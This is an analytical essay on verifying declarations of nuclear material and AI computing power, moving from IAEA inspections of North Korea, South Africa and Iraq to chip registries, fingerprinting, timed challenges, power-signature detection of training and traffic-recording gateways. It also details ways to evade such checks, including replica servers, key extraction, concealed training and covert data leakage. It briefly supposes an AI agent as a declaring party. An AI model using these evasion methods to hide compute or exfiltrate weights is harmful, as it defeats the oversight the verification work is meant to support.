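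The reactor's fuel was the other possible source of evidence. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions to find out whether those rods had been there since the reactor started in 1986. If North Korea had replaced the original fuel, it might have extracted plutonium from the rods it took out. But in May and June 1994, it unloaded the reactor so fast that the IAEA could no longer select the rods it needed. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond, but the inspectors could not have told where in the reactor each rod had been.

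The IAEA took only a few months to show that North Korea's original declaration was false, but it could not establish the true figure. In 2000, it estimated that verifying the declaration would take another three to four years, and North Korea would not discuss the work. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency was never able to verify the declaration.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

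South Africa's uranium declaration was true, but inspectors did not at first know that much of the material had come from bombs. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after secretly dismantling its weapons. By September 6, it had melted down the highly enriched uranium from the weapons and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. Its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later.

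The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that the declared list of facilities and material was incomplete. Inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had dug two shafts in the 1970s for nuclear tests. They saw a metal building that their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They found no evidence of a nuclear test there, and none had taken place, but they still did not know that South Africa had had a nuclear weapons program.

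In March 1993, six months after the report, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. The IAEA now had to find out whether the stock it was inspecting included all the weapons uranium.

Most of the answer came from records of the plant that had enriched the uranium. Enrichment divides the uranium-235 in the feed between the enriched product and the depleted waste, so the amounts have to balance:

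uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste

If the product and waste contain less uranium-235 than the feed, someone may have removed some of the product, or the measurements may be wrong. Small measurement errors matter because there is so much waste. For 500 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured uranium-235 content amounts to 50 kilograms, roughly what a simple uranium bomb needs.

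South Africa had measured its enriched uranium carefully, but not its depleted uranium, which it considered almost worthless. The IAEA's first calculation therefore showed a discrepancy. Its team reviewed thousands of operating records, including those from when the plant was shut down, and studied technical reports on how much uranium the plant had lost in chemical reactions. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this greatly reduced the discrepancy, to a level that normal uncertainties in the records could explain.

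The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made and found the declared amount consistent with that estimate. The records included the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. An audit of transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons, indicated that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. The team checked identification numbers on surviving bomb parts against the logbooks for each weapon.

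Much of the other evidence was gone. The president had ordered the destruction of documents about the weapons on March 17, 1993, and officials finished destroying them on March 23, the day before he announced the program. Neither organization had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament, drawn from this and similar experiences, is not to destroy evidence before inspectors can analyze it thoroughly.

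The IAEA reached cautious conclusions in September 1993, after 22 missions and more than 150 inspections over nearly two years. It had found records "consistent with the declared scope" of South Africa's program and no sign of undeclared facilities, but it was still investigating a discrepancy at a second enrichment plant. South Africa could in principle have falsified its records, but it would have had to make about 15 years of production figures, shutdowns and uranium transfers agree with one another and with the uranium that inspectors could measure. It also gave inspectors access to every site they asked to visit, unlike North Korea.

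### Iraq before and after the 1991 war

Inspectors can verify a country's declaration and still miss a weapons program, as they did in Iraq. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared nuclear material while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors with much wider powers. In June, they photographed trucks carrying away huge magnets for separating uranium isotopes, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The next month, Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment program. In September, inspectors found documents about its work on a bomb, and Iraqi forces surrounded them in a parking lot for four days to keep them from leaving with the papers. These discoveries took months and depended on the right to search undeclared sites and on intelligence about where to look.

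Proving that Iraq had nothing left took much longer. Inspectors learned more in 1995, when a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected and Iraq handed over a large collection of documents. They left the country in 1998 and did not return until late 2002. According to Kelley, the IAEA then documented thoroughly that Iraq had no nuclear program of any kind, because the earlier one had been completely destroyed in the early 1990s.

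The evidence about chemical and biological weapons was weaker. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping adequate records. Inspectors could find fragments of destroyed weapons but could not confirm that these accounted for everything Iraq had made. Such weapons are also easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and later found no stockpiles.

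The nuclear finding did not prevent the invasion either. Kelley also concludes that other countries may refuse to accept that a state has disarmed even when it has. He reports that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003, but its earlier obstruction had made suspicion seem reasonable. Coe and Vaynman argued that some of that obstruction was meant to protect Saddam Hussein himself.

### How the same evidence applies to exaggeration

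New START was meant to catch a party that had more weapons than the treaty allowed. The IAEA's ordinary inspections look for nuclear material that a state has diverted or failed to declare, and the UN inspectors in Iraq looked for weapons Iraq was supposed to have given up. In each case, the inspected state benefited from understating what it had, whereas a party to a simulated war is usually tempted to overstate it.

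This makes some treaty methods much less useful. For example, a missile that carried only dummies would pass New START's warhead count, so inspectors would also have to compare some of the covered objects with a trusted warhead.

Evidence about production can expose both understated and overstated declarations. In North Korea, it revealed more plutonium than the state had declared, and it could also have exposed an exaggerated claim. The Yongbyon reactor began operating in 1986 and could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, according to Albright. If North Korea had claimed 20 plutonium bombs in 1992, it would have had to explain where the rest of the plutonium came from. Claiming runs that never took place would also have required it to fake glove-box residue of the right age, matching waste and used fuel. Similarly, the records of South Africa's enrichment plant limited how many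 uranium bombs the country could plausibly have claimed.

These checks are less effective against small exaggerations. An estimate that a plant made enough material for five to eight bombs would rule out a claim of 20, but not a claim of eight by a state that had five. The checks also cannot show that a state turned the material into working weapons.

The rules of a simulated war could also change who has to supply the proof. In Iraq, inspectors treated weapons with no record of destruction as weapons that might still exist, and Iraq had to prove they were gone. A simulator could instead credit a party only with weapons that inspectors had confirmed. Missing records and refused inspections would then make the party look weaker, so nobody would have to search a whole country to disprove an exaggerated claim. But a party that refused inspections to protect a real secret would lose the same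 credit as one that was bluffing.

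## Estimates of AI compute that could go undeclared

In South Africa, inspectors used an enrichment plant's records to estimate the maximum number of uranium bombs the country could have built. Inspectors can similarly use chip production and sales records to estimate the maximum computing power a party could be hiding, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips.

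Large groups of chips also need a lot of power. Researchers measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A data center uses about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a data center with 100,000 of them uses about 100 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 90,000 American homes, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see.

### Subtracting the chips with known owners

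Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip counts from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for, or about 5 percent of the total.

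The figure of one million is a judgment to the nearest order of magnitude, so it could mean anything from roughly 300,000 to 3 million. It also depends on subtracting one large estimate from another. If the count of chips produced were 5 percent too low, another million chips would exist that nobody was looking for. Chips also differ in speed, so a million missing chips would amount to fewer than a million H100-equivalents if most were older models, and more if most were newer.

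The number of chips that count as missing depends on who the parties are. If China were a party, its estimated total would already include its 1.12 million chips, even without the names of the companies that own them. If the parties were companies, or AI agents running on a company's chips, the count would depend on knowing which company owns which chips.

The count is more useful for exposing exaggeration. If a party with 2 million known chips declares 4 million, it has to explain where it got the other 2 million, about twice the number that may be unaccounted for worldwide.

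Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch has identified hold only about 15 percent of the chips, or 3 million. Epoch found candidates in public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large facilities, so a broader search would find more.

### Resale, smuggling and rental

The first buyer of an AI chip may no longer own it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia and others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Distributors also supply many small resellers around the world. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller plans to divert them.

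Smuggling moves chips from one country's total to another's without changing the world total. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A party that wanted to declare chips it did not have could use similar replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine the labels for signs of tampering.

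Rental separates the owner of a chip from its user. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, so a party could use chips abroad without importing any. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies calculate each customer's use and submit it for audit:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A customer that ran 1,000 of them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days would use about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This figure measures past use, but a simulator needs an estimate of how much capacity a party could use during a war. A cloud company might cut off a customer as soon as fighting started, or the country hosting the chips might seize them. The owner, the customer and the host country could each declare the same chips, so the parties would have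 to agree on who may count them.

### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how easily outsiders could find sites of different sizes. The main clue is cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | If nobody is hiding the site | If someone is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
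| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Practically impossible to identify | Practically impossible to identify |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to find | Harder still |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size | Mostly detectable | Nobody can rule out such a site |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A much larger power supply and cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but still not possible to rule out |

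Satellites can search for undeclared data centers without permission from the country they observe. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them. Electricity records require the power company's help and cannot identify a site on their own. Other industries also use large, steady amounts of power, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW. Millions of ordinary American businesses each use about as much power as a 0.1 MW site would. Investigators can also use sales records, permits and information from employees, but smaller sites have fewer employees and leave fewer records.

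The 10 MW threshold depends largely on a single test of software that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The software identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the test didn't cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. With only four small sites, the true detection rate for such sites could be as high as 53 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than this public research suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

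Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more doubtful that searches for buildings would work against a government. They think a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips each if it already had the chips. Such a site would use about 6 MW, which is in the range that the satellite test did not cover. They think searches might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. The two studies largely agree once concealment is taken into account, since Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000-chip limit applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide.

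A state could also spread its chips across small sites, such as twenty sites of 5,000 chips instead of one of 100,000. Improvements in distributed training are making it easier to train an AI model across several locations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government would readily accept a 30 percent increase in cost to avoid detection. But hiding a million chips in sites of that size would require 200 sites, each with its own staff, power supply and deliveries.

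The smallest sites matter less for a party's total capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls a cluster of about eight H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable", but it would take 125,000 such clusters to hold a million chips. Small clusters could still be important for secret research. The paper cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A simulator could therefore count a party's chips almost correctly and still miss a discovery that made those chips much more useful.

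These estimates also go out of date quickly. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site that needs 6 MW today could provide the same capacity with about 2.3 MW in two years. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. A hidden reserve too small to affect a war today might therefore be large enough to affect one in a few years.

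### Following chips and questioning people

Because buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips. Each country would report its chips and data centers to a registry. Inspectors would visit the sites, check a random sample of chips against the registry and use cameras to make sure none left. They would also monitor factories so that every new chip entered the registry. Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up a registry and inspections in less than a year if they had the political will. Millions of existing chips would still be a problem because nobody has tracked them all centrally. If countries tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began.

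In a working paper for RAND, an American research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "layers" of verification:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. devices that record data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
4. programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with employees
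6. intelligence gathering by governments

The second and third layers alone cannot reveal a hidden site, because someone has to install the devices there. Baker and colleagues therefore combine them with two other methods: tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, and putting chips in tamper-proof servers that block work that breaks the rules. The first layer could use similar locks inside the chips, but older chips might need replacing. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

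Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements to these layers. They think an inspected party could evade both even if inspectors used them well, though trying to evade them might create more potential whistleblowers.

The last three layers depend on how many people know the secret. If each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent with 300 people and 14 percent with 30. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large AI project would be hard to keep secret. But a state could choose a smaller group, vet its members and watch them. As AI systems take over more research, a secret project will also need fewer people. If the party making a declaration were itself an AI agent, very few people might know what it was running,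 although people would probably still have to build and maintain its data centers.

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site, at least one would find it 87.5 percent of the time. But a government that controlled the factories, the inspectors' movements and the employees could weaken all three at once.

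Strong checks on declared sites cannot make up for weak detection of undeclared ones. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching misuse at a declared data center but only a 40 percent chance of finding an undeclared one, a party that wanted to cheat would build an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part.

### Checks on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald consider ten checks the United States could introduce within about a year to find out whether exported chips have gone to forbidden places or users. Several would also help verify a declaration of computing power.

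| Check | Rated effectiveness | Rated access | Use in a simulated settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centers | High | Invasive | Confirming that declared chips exist and work |
| Requests to send in randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Confirming that a party still has the chips it declared |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | High | Not invasive | Checking which country a chip is in |
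| Remote video inspections | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Checking that declared chips have not moved |
| Sales and shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Tracing chips to a buyer |

For the second check, the US government would choose serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If a party had declared 2 percent more chips than it could produce on request, 149 random requests would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The short deadline would make it harder to bring in chips from elsewhere. Inspectors would still have to detect replicas and chips with altered serial numbers. The check would cause little disruption, because data centers already replace chips that fail. In one group of 1,056 chips, the replacement rate was about 0.45 percent a year.

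The timing check works because signals in optical fiber travel only about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies over fiber within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. A slower reply does not show that the chip is farther away, because something else may have delayed it. Only chips that are switched on and connected can reply, so the method cannot locate chips in storage or at a site cut off from the internet.

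US export checks would also cover the two sides of a settlement unequally, because they do not verify chips that stay in the United States or chips that another country makes for itself. A rival of the United States would therefore need other evidence before accepting an American declaration.

### How far to trust the estimates

The studies disagree most about whether anyone can trust AI chips to report on themselves. Avellar and Grunewald rate the timing check as highly effective even against buyers with government links, though their ratings are judgments, not test results. They acknowledge that a buyer could manipulate the timing or gain control of the servers. Scher and Thiergart expect secure location reporting to take at least two years to develop. They worry most that someone could extract a chip's secret key and use it to make another chip impersonate the first.

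Baker and colleagues are also skeptical of current chips, citing 55 flaws that researchers found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. Avellar and Grunewald's standard is that a check can be worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers evade it. But in a settlement between major powers, one successful deception might decide the result, so the more cautious estimates are a better guide.

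The studies also differ in how optimistic they are about hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before controls on new chips or monitored data centers do. They assume that those controls would work and note that governments could shut down the factories or data centers as a last resort. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance, because they found a plausible response to every method of cheating they identified. But they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they say that most of the necessary technology does not yet exist or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Their paper has not been formally peer reviewed. For a settlement in the next year or two, the parties would have to rely mainly on registries, inspections, employees and intelligence agencies.

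### An interval instead of a single number

This evidence supports a range for each party's total computing power. The lower end is the capacity inspectors have confirmed, and the upper end adds the most the party could plausibly be hiding.

Suppose party A opens its data centers, provides complete sales records and lets employees speak to inspectors. The inspectors confirm 2 million H100-equivalents and conclude that A could be hiding at most another 100,000. Party B allows fewer visits, so the inspectors confirm 1.6 million and cannot rule out up to 700,000 more. A therefore has between 2 and 2.1 million and B has between 1.6 and 2.3 million, so B may have more compute than A even though the inspectors confirmed less.

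The number of chips unaccounted for worldwide limits how the simulator can combine such intervals. If two closed parties could each be hiding up to 700,000 H100-equivalents, but only a million were unaccounted for worldwide, they could not both be at the top of their intervals.

The simulator could run the war with B's compute at each end of its interval to see how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose B has a 45 percent chance of winning with its confirmed capacity and a 55 percent chance with the largest reserve it could be hiding. If the settlement gives B 45 percent of the value in dispute, B does at least as well by accepting as by fighting, even with the full reserve, as long as a real war would do it damage worth at least 10 percent of that value. If the damage would be smaller, a hidden reserve could give B reason to reject the result, and the parties would need better evidence about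 B's undeclared chips before relying on the settlement.

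## Experiments that tie a compute claim to actual chips

The lower end of each party's range of computing power counts only the chips that inspectors have confirmed. To confirm them, inspectors need tests that only working chips can pass. Checking labels is not enough, because smugglers have allegedly used labeled replicas to stand in for missing servers. Researchers have proposed several such tests since 2025, but most have tried them only in simulation or on no more than a few dozen chips.

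### Identifying a chip

Some AI chips support attestation, in which the chip signs a report about its identity and the software it runs. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it along with the report, and the inspector checks the signature using the manufacturer's records. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report.

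The signature shows only that someone used the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that an owner might extract the key with laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam. A party wanting to look stronger could then sell its chips and keep signing for them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that Nvidia does not claim to stop advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have already broken its system at low cost.

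Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead. An Nvidia H200 has 132 processing units that run in parallel. In each round of the test, every unit waits for a short random time and then tries to add 1 to a shared counter. The value each unit reads shows its place in the order, which depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences. The values from many rounds form the chip's fingerprint. The inspector supplies a seed that sets the waiting times, and each new seed produces a different fingerprint, so the host cannot reuse an old one.

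Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s. They ran two seeds ten times each on every chip, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They stored eight runs from each set of ten as a record and matched the other two to the closest record. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100.

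At the single-run rate, an inspector who checked 1,000 honest chips once each would mistake about 12 for the wrong chip, so he would have to repeat the test before accusing anyone. A registry of a million chips would also contain many more near-matches than a registry of 24. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same after transport or temperature changes, or whether a host could calculate a fingerprint without the chip.

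The inspector needs a stored record for every seed and can use each seed only once. With eight runs per seed, recording enough fingerprints for a year of weekly checks would take about 20 minutes per chip. The chip could then leave the inspector's sight. A later match would show that it was the same chip, as a seal would, but not who owned it.

It is less useful for locating a chip. A host that made a 2.9-second test run 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide moving the chip about 2,900 kilometers.

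#### Checking the model and the location

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of a chip's memory. The tests used five rented chips, each a different model. On one chip that ran at full load for six hours, the delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of the average.

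Their software told two chips apart with 100 percent accuracy, but the chips were different models with different numbers of processing units. The researchers did not test two chips of the same model, and cite earlier research for that case. Their results are therefore better evidence that inspectors can recognize a chip's model than that they can identify an individual chip. The older V100 had a single memory area, while the H200's units formed two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's part of the memory took 31 extra cycles. The B200's units formed two groups of 74, with a delay of 30 cycles. Because of these differences, a host would have trouble passing off a V100 as either newer chip.

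To check location, Alpay and Alpay timed signals to the B200's host machine from 169 measurement devices around the world. The shortest round trip took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometers of the device that recorded it. After they discarded one device with an impossible reading, the remaining measurements placed the machine within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They could place the V100, which had fewer devices nearby, only within 270 kilometers.

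A host could still put an ordinary computer at the claimed site to answer for a chip elsewhere, because the devices timed replies from the machine's network connection, not from the chip. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this since the ordinary computer cannot reproduce it, but ruling it out would require timing the fingerprint itself.

### Testing speed and memory

A genuine chip may be damaged, overheated or busy with other work, so Monfared and colleagues test what a chip can deliver by giving it random problems and timing the answers. One problem is to multiply two large matrices, which is most of what AI chips do when they run language models. The inspector sends a seed, and the chip uses it to generate matrices A and B and returns their product, C.

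The inspector can check C with a less powerful chip. He chooses a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two match with probability at most 1/2, so a wrong answer passes five checks with probability at most 1/32. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. Each check multiplies a matrix by a list three times, at about 2n² operations each, so five checks take about 30n². For n = 16,384, the chip does about 1,100 times as much work as the inspector. AI chips round their results, so the inspector has to allow for small differences.

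Monfared and colleagues describe three other kinds of problem:

- **Hash puzzles:** the chip tries inputs until one produces a hash below a set value. Solution times vary widely, so the inspector has to average about 900 puzzles for a 10 percent slowdown to stand out at three standard deviations.
- **Repeated squaring:** each step needs the result of the one before, so extra chips cannot speed up a single calculation. The times are much more predictable.
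- **Memory tests:** the inspector fills part of the chip's memory with random data. Later, without warning, he asks for a hash that requires reading the data in an unpredictable order. If the host has moved 20 gigabytes to outside memory over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, the answer takes about 0.4 seconds longer.

In tests on an Nvidia T4, a modest chip from 2018, hash puzzles took longer when the chip was also running a small language model, and longer still with a larger one. The inspector can therefore tell from the delay when other work is using the chip. Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as indicators of use and do not claim they would catch every determined cheat.

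#### Why every site has to answer at once

The problems favor AI chips over ordinary processors, but an identical chip somewhere else can solve them just as well. Monfared and colleagues accept this because they only want to exclude other kinds of hardware. In a simulated settlement, a host could use the same chips to solve the problems for several sites.

Suppose a host declares 10,000 chips but has 8,000. If the inspector tests one site at a time, the host can forward each site's problems to idle chips elsewhere. If the inspector tests all the sites at once and assigns 60 seconds of work per declared chip, the 8,000 chips need 75 seconds to finish. The inspector must allow some extra time for slow chips and network delays. With a 66-second deadline, a host with 8,000 chips could declare up to 8,800 and still pass.

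The host could also rent the missing 2,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, renting them for a one-hour test would cost $6,000. If the test could come at any time during a month, the host would have to rent them for the whole month, which would cost about $4.3 million. That is still far less than the $60 million needed to buy them at $30,000 each. Fingerprints would help only if the inspector had registered the chips earlier and knew who owned them.

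### Markets that pay for claimed capacity

Decentralized compute markets pay owners to connect their chips to a shared network, which already gives owners a reason to lie about their computing power. In April 2024, people hoping to earn rewards tried to connect many fake chips to one of these markets, io.net. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, as putting the number at about 1.8 million.

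Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the network had recently appeared to have more than half a million machines. The company's first tests reduced the count to 120,000 "verified" machines, but people had found ways to pass those tests too. Shadid's final figure was about 12,000 real, active chips that the network could use, a tenth of the verified count. These figures come from the company, which critics were then accusing of exaggerating its supply.

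The io.net team began sending heavy jobs to machines it suspected were fake, according to notes from a company Q&A session in IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*. Machines with no real computing power failed the jobs, and the network banned them. The method is a simple version of the timed challenge, though the evidence is secondhand.

Checking every machine all the time would use up capacity that customers want to buy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, propose random spot checks that are frequent enough to make over-claiming unprofitable. In a simplified version, a host gains g per day by over-claiming and loses a deposit D if caught. If the daily chance of a check is q and a check catches the lie with probability d, over-claiming does not pay when

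q × d × D ≥ g

If lying earns $100 a day, the deposit is $5,000 and a check has a 90 percent chance of detecting the lie, then the daily chance of a check, q, has to be at least 2.2 percent to deter lying, or about one check every 45 days. A market can recover from the lies it misses between checks, but a simulated war may produce its result after a single declaration, and the gain from lying could exceed any deposit a party was willing to put up.

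Even honest hosts may disagree about how much capacity they have. Li and colleagues compared ratings based on manufacturers' specifications with ratings they adjusted using measurements. For four kinds of chip, the two ratings differed by about 10 to 74 percent. The researchers work for the company that developed the rating system, and others cannot reproduce the adjusted figures from the specifications alone. Still, differences this large would matter in a simulator that converted every chip into H100-equivalents, so the parties would need to agree on a common test.

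### Detecting training from a data center's power use

Chips that pass every capacity test may still be used for undeclared work. For example, a party could declare that its chips are running existing AI models (inference) while secretly using them to train a stronger one, which would soon make its declaration out of date.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether an inspector could detect this with a power meter outside the host's control. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the data center's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Inference also makes power use fluctuate, but without a steady rhythm.

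The rhythm of training drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so the detector has to follow it. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies in each. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps)/36

L is the logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the median frequency in that frame. A path loses one point for each step to a neighboring frequency, so it scores well only if it follows a strong rhythm that changes slowly. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of simulated honest recordings would exceed it.

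When the host did not try to hide, the detector found training in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding training. Most had little effect on the detector, but the strongest hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. An inspector can combine recordings over a longer period. For each recording, the researchers calculated p, the chance that honest work would score at least as high, and converted it to 1/(2√p). They multiplied the results and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so five such recordings in a row would raise the alarm.

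After a day, this test had caught 87 percent of the runs that used the strongest concealment, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Watching for longer would not have caught many more, because for 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter language model, however, this concealment required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, training that would normally take 30 days would take about 58 on the same chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not know whether the increase would be as large for the largest models, or whether a host could hide with less extra computation.

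All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. Published measurements support the model of training, but the researchers designed the model of inference and have not checked it against a real data center. Some legitimate work, including large batches of inference, also has a regular rhythm and could trigger an alarm. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, monitoring 100 compliant data centers would produce at least one false alarm about 10 percent of the time.

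Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment on real hardware by Gargiulo and Kulp, in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. The probe took readings about a million times faster than a typical data center meter, and few hosts would let a rival attach one.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

An inspector could also check what chips are doing by recording everything that enters and leaves the data center. But the host would not want a rival's device reading its data, and the inspector would not trust a device that the host controlled. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that does not require both sides to trust any one processor.

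The gateway works as follows:

1. All the data passes through the gateway, which hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
2. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without interfering. The host can confirm that the inspector receives nothing except hashes.
3. The gateway replaces arbitrary numbers in the data's addressing information, which could otherwise carry hidden messages. Each side commits to random numbers before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two sets, so neither side controls the replacements.
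4. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The host supplies the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that the results match.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. An inspector could guess a very short text from its hash, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

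By one estimate, the host of a cluster of 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center, and more efficient storage could reduce this considerably.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches, and the host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte AI model in less than three days. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable could remove most of this leak.

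So far, Cankaya and colleagues have built only a software simulation of the gateway, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that filters traffic at 100 gigabits per second, but nobody has tested the complete gateway against an attacker. The gateway also cannot detect a hidden cable or radio link, so inspectors would still have to monitor the building.

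In a simulated settlement, a long traffic record could make borrowed chips easier to detect. A host that brought in chips a week before an inspection would have no record of their work over the previous year, but the record would look the same if the host had owned the chips all along and left them idle.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a security processor that monitors each AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. A protective enclosure would show signs of tampering. For promises about future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip permanently if someone tried to break in. In principle, rivals could use such a system to enforce part of a settlement, for example by limiting what the losing side could do with its chips.

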